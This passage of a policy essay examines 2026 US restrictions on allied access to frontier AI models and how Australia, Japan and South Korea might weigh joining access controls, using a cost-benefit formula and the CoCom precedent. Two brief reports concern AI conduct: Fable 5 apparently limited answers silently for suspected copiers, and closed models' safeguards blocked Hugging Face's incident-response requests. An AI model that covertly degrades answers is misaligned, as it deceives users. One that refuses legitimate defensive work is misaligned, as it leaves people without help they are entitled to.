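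The official response was mild. The Signals Directorate said it was working with American and other partners on the implications of frontier models and remained "committed to continuing our longstanding collaboration on cybersecurity" with Washington. On 22 June the five countries' signals agencies issued a rare joint warning that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats, according to The Guardian's *AI models that can take down governments and business months away* (2026). Intelligence agencies evidently went on cooperating as before, but this did not protect the allies from the Commerce Department, whose order still barred citizens of four of the five countries from two of the most capable models.

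Critics outside government objected more strongly. The *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) complains that the order put Australians in the same category as adversaries, and that the cut-off disrupted a memorandum of understanding the Australian government had signed on 31 March. Such an agreement with Anthropic could not have prevented the cut-off, because a developer has to obey American law whatever it has promised a foreign customer.

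Fable 5 returned to Australia on 2 July, but Mythos did not. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reports that only certain American organisations had regained access to Mythos by then.

Several Australian experts responded by calling for AI built in Australia. Phil Laufenberg, chief AI officer at La Trobe University, warned in Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic's most advanced AI* that if access to a model can be revoked, any process relying on it could break without notice. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University wants local models that reflect Australian regulations and industry needs. Neither names an Australian model that could do what Mythos does.

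Australia could also make itself useful to American developers. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, suggests letting them train models in Australian data centres, which would relieve the strain on the American power grid and bring leading researchers to Australia. The Australian government would have to compromise on copyright law, which deters companies from training there. The data centres would give the United States a stake in Australia's security rules, but they would take years to build, and a licence requirement could still bar Australians from using models trained in Australia.

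Australia's tech companies would lose little business in China by checking their customers, but its exporters might lose a lot if Beijing retaliated. After Canberra called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, Beijing imposed tariffs or other barriers on Australian barley, wine, coal and several other products, and took years to remove them all. It left iron ore alone because Chinese steelmakers needed it. Farmers and winemakers would therefore bear much of the risk of a policy that would mainly benefit banks, utilities and security agencies.

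### AUKUS as a channel for AI

AUKUS, Australia's security pact with Britain and the United States, already covers AI under Pillar II, its part on advanced military technology. In a trial in Britain in April 2023, the three countries exchanged AI models for recognising military targets and retrained them while drones were in flight. The governments could share those models because they controlled them, but they do not control Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

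AUKUS also led BIS to lift most of its licence requirements for exports to Australia and Britain in April 2024. That change didn't help in June 2026, because the is-informed letter created a new licence requirement for two models.

The Economist compares the order with the McMahon Act of 1946, by which Congress ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had shared its early research with the Americans. Full cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown it could build its own bomb. This precedent is discouraging for Australia, which has no prospect of matching Anthropic.

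The AUKUS exemption for military exports is a better fit, since Australia had to change its law to get it. The exemption also shows how two governments can share vetting. An Australian company must enrol as an authorised user before it can benefit, and both governments check the company.

A similar arrangement for models would require BIS to exempt authorised Australian users from any future order, and Australia to punish users who passed on their access. It might work well for the Signals Directorate and for companies that run power grids. It would not help a clinic in Perth that uses Fable 5 to summarise research, unless the two governments were willing to vet thousands of ordinary customers. It also would not bind the US government in an emergency. The Strategist also uses defence-industry cooperation as its model, which suggests that the idea has some support in Canberra's security circles.

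### How the three compare

| | Japan | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known users of Mythos before the order | Government and several financial institutions | Planned for Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the internet security agency | Security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Exposure to China | Chip-tool sales and rare earths | Memory-chip factories, consumer business | Farm and mineral exports |
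| Domestic alternative | Fugu, which relies on other firms' models; specialised AI | National models and a pool of 10,000 processors | Little beyond proposals |
| Main bargaining asset | Chipmaking tools and materials | High-bandwidth memory | Land, energy and close security ties |
| Main request or agreement in 2026 | Wider access and early warning of software flaws | Memorandum with Anthropic | Memorandum of 31 March |

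RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* lists what allies contribute to competition with China, including parts of the supply chain, their own AI markets and their relations with third countries. By that measure, South Korea and Japan have more to offer than Australia. South Korea can put the most pressure on Washington because American AI chips depend on Korean memory, but it is the ally whose company the White House rejected. Australia has little bargaining power, though its export law is already the closest to America's.

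All three could fall back on Chinese open-weight models, though these are somewhat less capable and less trusted. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Beijing security company 360, puts Chinese models 20 to 30 per cent behind American ones in basic capability, according to The Next Web. New Chinese models may also become harder to get. The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report in August that Beijing was considering limiting overseas access to some of its leading models. If it did, a country relying on older Chinese models would fall further behind with each new release.

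None of the three governments has publicly offered to police access to American models, and the United States has not published a specific request. If it made one, Australia could probably move first, at the lowest cost to its technology companies. Japan could act under its existing trade law but would worry more about its toolmakers. South Korea would find it easiest to go last, because its law lets it adopt controls that a group of partners has already agreed on, and China would find it harder to single it out if Japan and Australia had already acted.

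## When joining pays for an ally

Australia, Japan and South Korea have not offered to police access to American models, perhaps because doing so would not yet be worthwhile for them. An ally that joins can be fairly sure of drawbacks such as losing customers and angering China. In return, it gets a better chance of keeping its own access to the models, which helps only if Washington honours the arrangement and the ally has no good alternative.

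### A formula for the decision

The formula below is illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the numbers are invented.

- V is the value to the ally of using American models.
- S is the value of the best substitute.
- p is the ally's chance of keeping access if it joins the controls.
- q is its chance of keeping access if it stays out.
- C is the cost of joining, in lost sales and retaliation.

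An ally that joins expects pV + (1 − p)S − C, because it falls back on the substitute if it loses access and pays C either way. An ally that stays out expects qV + (1 − q)S. Subtracting one from the other, joining pays if:

(p − q)(V − S) > C

Suppose Washington asks Norway to make its cloud companies identify their customers. Norway values access to American models at 100 and has no substitute. It thinks joining would cost 30 and raise its chance of keeping access from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected gain is 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is more than the cost, so Norway joins.

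| Case | p | q | V | S | Gain from joining | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 30 | Join |
| Less reliable promise | 0.7 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 30 | Refuse |
| Better substitute | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 24 | 30 | Refuse |

Norway pays the whole cost of joining but gains only a fraction of the models' value, because it might have kept access without joining. A small change in the numbers could therefore make it refuse. With the other numbers unchanged, Norway refuses if p drops below 0.8 or S rises above 25.

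The formula leaves out some reasons for joining, such as wanting to slow China's progress or loyalty to a country that would defend Norway in a war. A government that cares about these would accept a higher cost. The formula also treats Norway as a single buyer, but the banks that gain access and the exporters that suffer retaliation are different companies.

### How much better American models are

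*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. An earlier version of Fable had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. An ally that distrusts Chinese models could download Ergo and keep it, but it could not count on Amazon to publish a successor.

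These lags are measured against models that anyone can buy. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. An ally bargaining for early access wants those private models.

The lag in hacking skills, which prompted the June restrictions, seems longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, compared with four months for general ability in May. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for a Chinese model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier ones. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the lag has since grown.

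Even a short lag behind frontier models matters a good deal in cyber defence, because attackers can download open-weight models too. Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A bank with a model six months ahead of GLM-5.3 has a chance to repair its software first, which it would not have if it relied on GLM-5.3 itself. Britain has some evidence that better models help. Its AI minister said two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

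For routine work, the substitutes are much closer. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on the marketplace OpenRouter rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. That share is measured in tokens, which overstates the importance of cheap models. In June, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) put the price of a million output tokens at $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Customers who pay 14 times as much presumably get something DeepSeek doesn't offer. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects open models to keep winning repetitive automation, while closed developers may pull ahead elsewhere by training on feedback from their users (Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026)).

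Running the best open-weight models is also harder than downloading them. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, promotes open models but concedes that most people who have the largest ones can't run them. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends a set-up with at least 64 AI processors. The best open model that fits on one server scored about ten points below the leader. A clinic in Bergen would need a cloud company to run Kimi for it, probably on American chips, whose export the United States also controls.

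Occasionally the substitute is better. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company tried to use closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used GLM instead, @IT reports. A company with trusted access to a version of the closed models with fewer safeguards might not have needed GLM.

S is therefore close to V for a firm that wants help with invoices, and well below V for an agency looking for software flaws. If Norway's S were 80, joining would be worth only 0.4 × 20 = 8, and Washington could ask for very little in return.

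### Whether joining makes access safer

The June order gave allies no reason to think that cooperation would protect them. Japan had already restricted exports of its chipmaking tools at Washington's request, but the order cut it off along with every other country, so p and q in the formula were equal.

Customers whose governments had promised nothing then regained access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Fable 5 was open to users worldwide from 1 July. Anthropic had launched it three days before the order, and by 5 December foreigners had been able to buy it or a successor on about 160 of 179 days, nearly 90 per cent of the time. If Norway used that share as its estimate of q, even a perfect guarantee of access would be worth only (1 − 0.9) × 100 = 10, a third of the cost of joining.

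One interruption is weak evidence about the future, and a government that expects more orders would set q lower. It would also set q much lower for Mythos, which has never been on general sale.

The reversals of 2026 did more to lower p. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* relays reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told G7 leaders the ban showed the dangers of relying on American models. In it, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, argues that allies won't adopt American AI if Washington keeps restricting it without warning. In October, Britain regained early access to new models, which the White House had asked developers to withhold. The British minister said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped secure the change, but few allies can arrange such a summit.

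An ally can't judge its chances under the rules because it hasn't seen them. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the National Security Agency's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

Developers also pose some risk. Ferren recounts that Anthropic apologised in June because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy it. A promise from Washington would not protect an ally's companies from such limits.

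Distrust alone would not keep an ally from joining, though. If Norway lowered its estimates to 0.6 with joining and 0.2 without, the difference would still be 0.4 and Norway would still join. The difference disappears if Washington treats allies that joined no better in a crisis than allies that did not. A Chicago Policy Review article proposes a framework that would tell allies what determines their level of access, when Washington may restrict it, and how they are protected from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would commit to common security standards, incident reporting, checks on users, and limits on sharing access with others. An ally that had met these commitments could then point to a written promise.

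### Compensation for uneven costs

Park recommends offsetting the uneven costs of American controls, which reduces C in the formula. Norway refused by a margin of 10 when the promise was less reliable and by 6 when the substitute was better, so compensation above those amounts would have changed its decision in each case. An ally with little exposure to China might need no compensation.

Compensation could take the form of market access rather than cash. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that if South Korea stopped transferring technologies with potential military uses to China, it would become a more trusted partner and gain wider access to allied markets, which would gradually offset its lost exports. But a memory-chip maker would lose Chinese orders at once and take years to win new customers. The argument also assumes that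 allied markets stay open, and Washington has recently put tariffs on its allies' goods.

Model-access controls would probably cost less in lost sales than the equipment controls did. A cloud company in Oslo that turned away some Chinese-owned customers would lose far less than a toolmaker such as ASML that gave up sales to China. Retaliation is a larger risk than lost sales, and harder to insure against. Beijing could restrict critical minerals again, and the United States itself has little buffer against a long cut-off of heavy rare earths, according to research cited by Just Security, so it could hardly promise to supply Japan.

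Washington can also lower C by asking for less. Norway would join in all three cases in the table if its cost were 10 instead of 30.

### Customers who move to the country that stays out

Suppose resellers in each of Japan, Australia and South Korea earn 10 from Chinese-owned customers, and each country expects retaliation worth 20 if it joins. The gain from joining is 40, as in Norway's starting case.

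1. Australia joins first. It gives up sales of 10 and suffers retaliation of 20, a cost of 30.
2. Australia's former customers divide themselves between the other two countries, whose resellers now earn 15 each. Japan joins at a cost of 35.
3. Japan's customers all move to South Korea, whose resellers now earn 30. Joining would cost South Korea 50, so it refuses.

South Korea free-rides on its neighbours' controls by taking the business they gave up, and it still benefits if those controls slow China's military. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers gained in much the same way from the American equipment controls.

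A single holdout does more harm to model-access controls than its market share suggests, because a Chinese lab needs only one place to open accounts. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more generally that separate national regimes leave gaps between jurisdictions, where circumvention tends to happen.

Retaliation has the opposite effect, because Beijing has a harder time singling out the last country to join. If South Korea expected retaliation of only 5, its loss from joining would be 35, and it would join. Which effect is stronger depends on how many customers move and how angry Beijing remains, and there is no good evidence on either for AI models.

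Washington can deny a free rider some of the benefits. It can't exclude South Korea from the security that comes from a weaker Chinese military, but it can withhold Mythos, and doing so lowers q. The November rule on rented chips contains a similar threat to countries that "tolerate evasion". A less hostile remedy is to make sure every member can enforce the rules. Wolf and Weinstein, two American export-control specialists, want the allies to agree on what legal powers and resources each national agency needs, because a new international regime might take many years to create.

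### Whether the American lead will last

The case for lasting American leverage rests mainly on computing power. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security found that in 2025 the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. Qian examines several supposed Chinese advantages in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and finds most of them overstated. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for its lack of advanced chips and memory. Chinese researchers also haven't gone home in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

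Recent controls may be widening the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed releases because it had less access to AI chips, and suggests the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. The nine-month figure is a projection, and Raschka's measurements put the best Chinese model only three months behind. Licence restrictions may also shrink the supply of substitutes. @IT reports that Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and K3, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model in the Qwen 3.8 series.

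Critics reply that restricting access creates competitors. The Indian Express' *US gatekeeping AI will only lead to diffusion* argues that American bans on chips and space technology pushed China to develop its own, and that shutting allies out of AI models could push developers worldwide towards Chinese open models. The space programme supports this argument better than chips do, because China still depends on older foreign machines to make chips and gets poor yields from them.

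The surge in use of Chinese models is even weaker evidence, because it began before the order and price explains much of it. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that OpenRouter's customers used 25 trillion tokens on Chinese models in the last week of June, more than double the level at the end of May. But Zhipu released a strong new model that same month, and Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, attributed its move to Chinese models to cost.

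Both sides could be right over different periods. Suppose Norway has a substitute worth 40 and refuses to join. If Washington threatens to cut off countries that stay out, and Norway lowers q from 0.5 to 0.3, the gain from joining becomes 0.6 × 60 = 36 and Norway joins. But the same threat gives Norway a reason to fund European models and teach its companies to run Chinese ones. Once the substitute is worth more than 50, Norway refuses again, and Washington's only larger threat is a complete cut-off. The threat therefore works only until substitutes improve enough, which the 2026 evidence suggests would take a few months for office work and longer for cyber defence.

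### CoCom and the Cold War precedent

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from communist countries. CoCom had no treaty. Its members agreed on common lists of restricted goods by consensus and enforced them under their own laws.

The United States began with a threat in the Battle Act of 1951, which provided for ending American aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. But presidents wanted Western Europe to recover, so they kept granting exceptions and never ended an ally's aid under the act. Breaking the rules therefore put an ally's aid at little risk. The allies cooperated anyway, largely because they too feared the Soviet Union. When that fear eased after the Korean War, they got the lists of restricted goods cut sharply.

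In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno traces CoCom's strength largely to American leadership, including Washington's willingness to restrain its own exporters. In the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, which made it awkward to press the others for restraint. The Dutch could have made a similar complaint about the licences BIS granted to American toolmakers supplying SMIC.

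Coercing allies went badly in 1982, when the Reagan administration extended American controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies against the order, and President Reagan lifted it within five months.

CoCom also had free riders. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, both from member countries, secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The sales undid some of the protection that the group's controls were meant to provide.

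The closest precedent for trading access for controls came later in the 1980s, when Washington offered countries outside CoCom easier licences for American technology if they adopted comparable controls. Neutral countries such as Switzerland and Finland accepted because they wanted American electronics and had few alternatives as good. A Finnish company that bought an American computer under this arrangement also kept it if relations worsened, whereas a provider can cut off access to a hosted model within hours.
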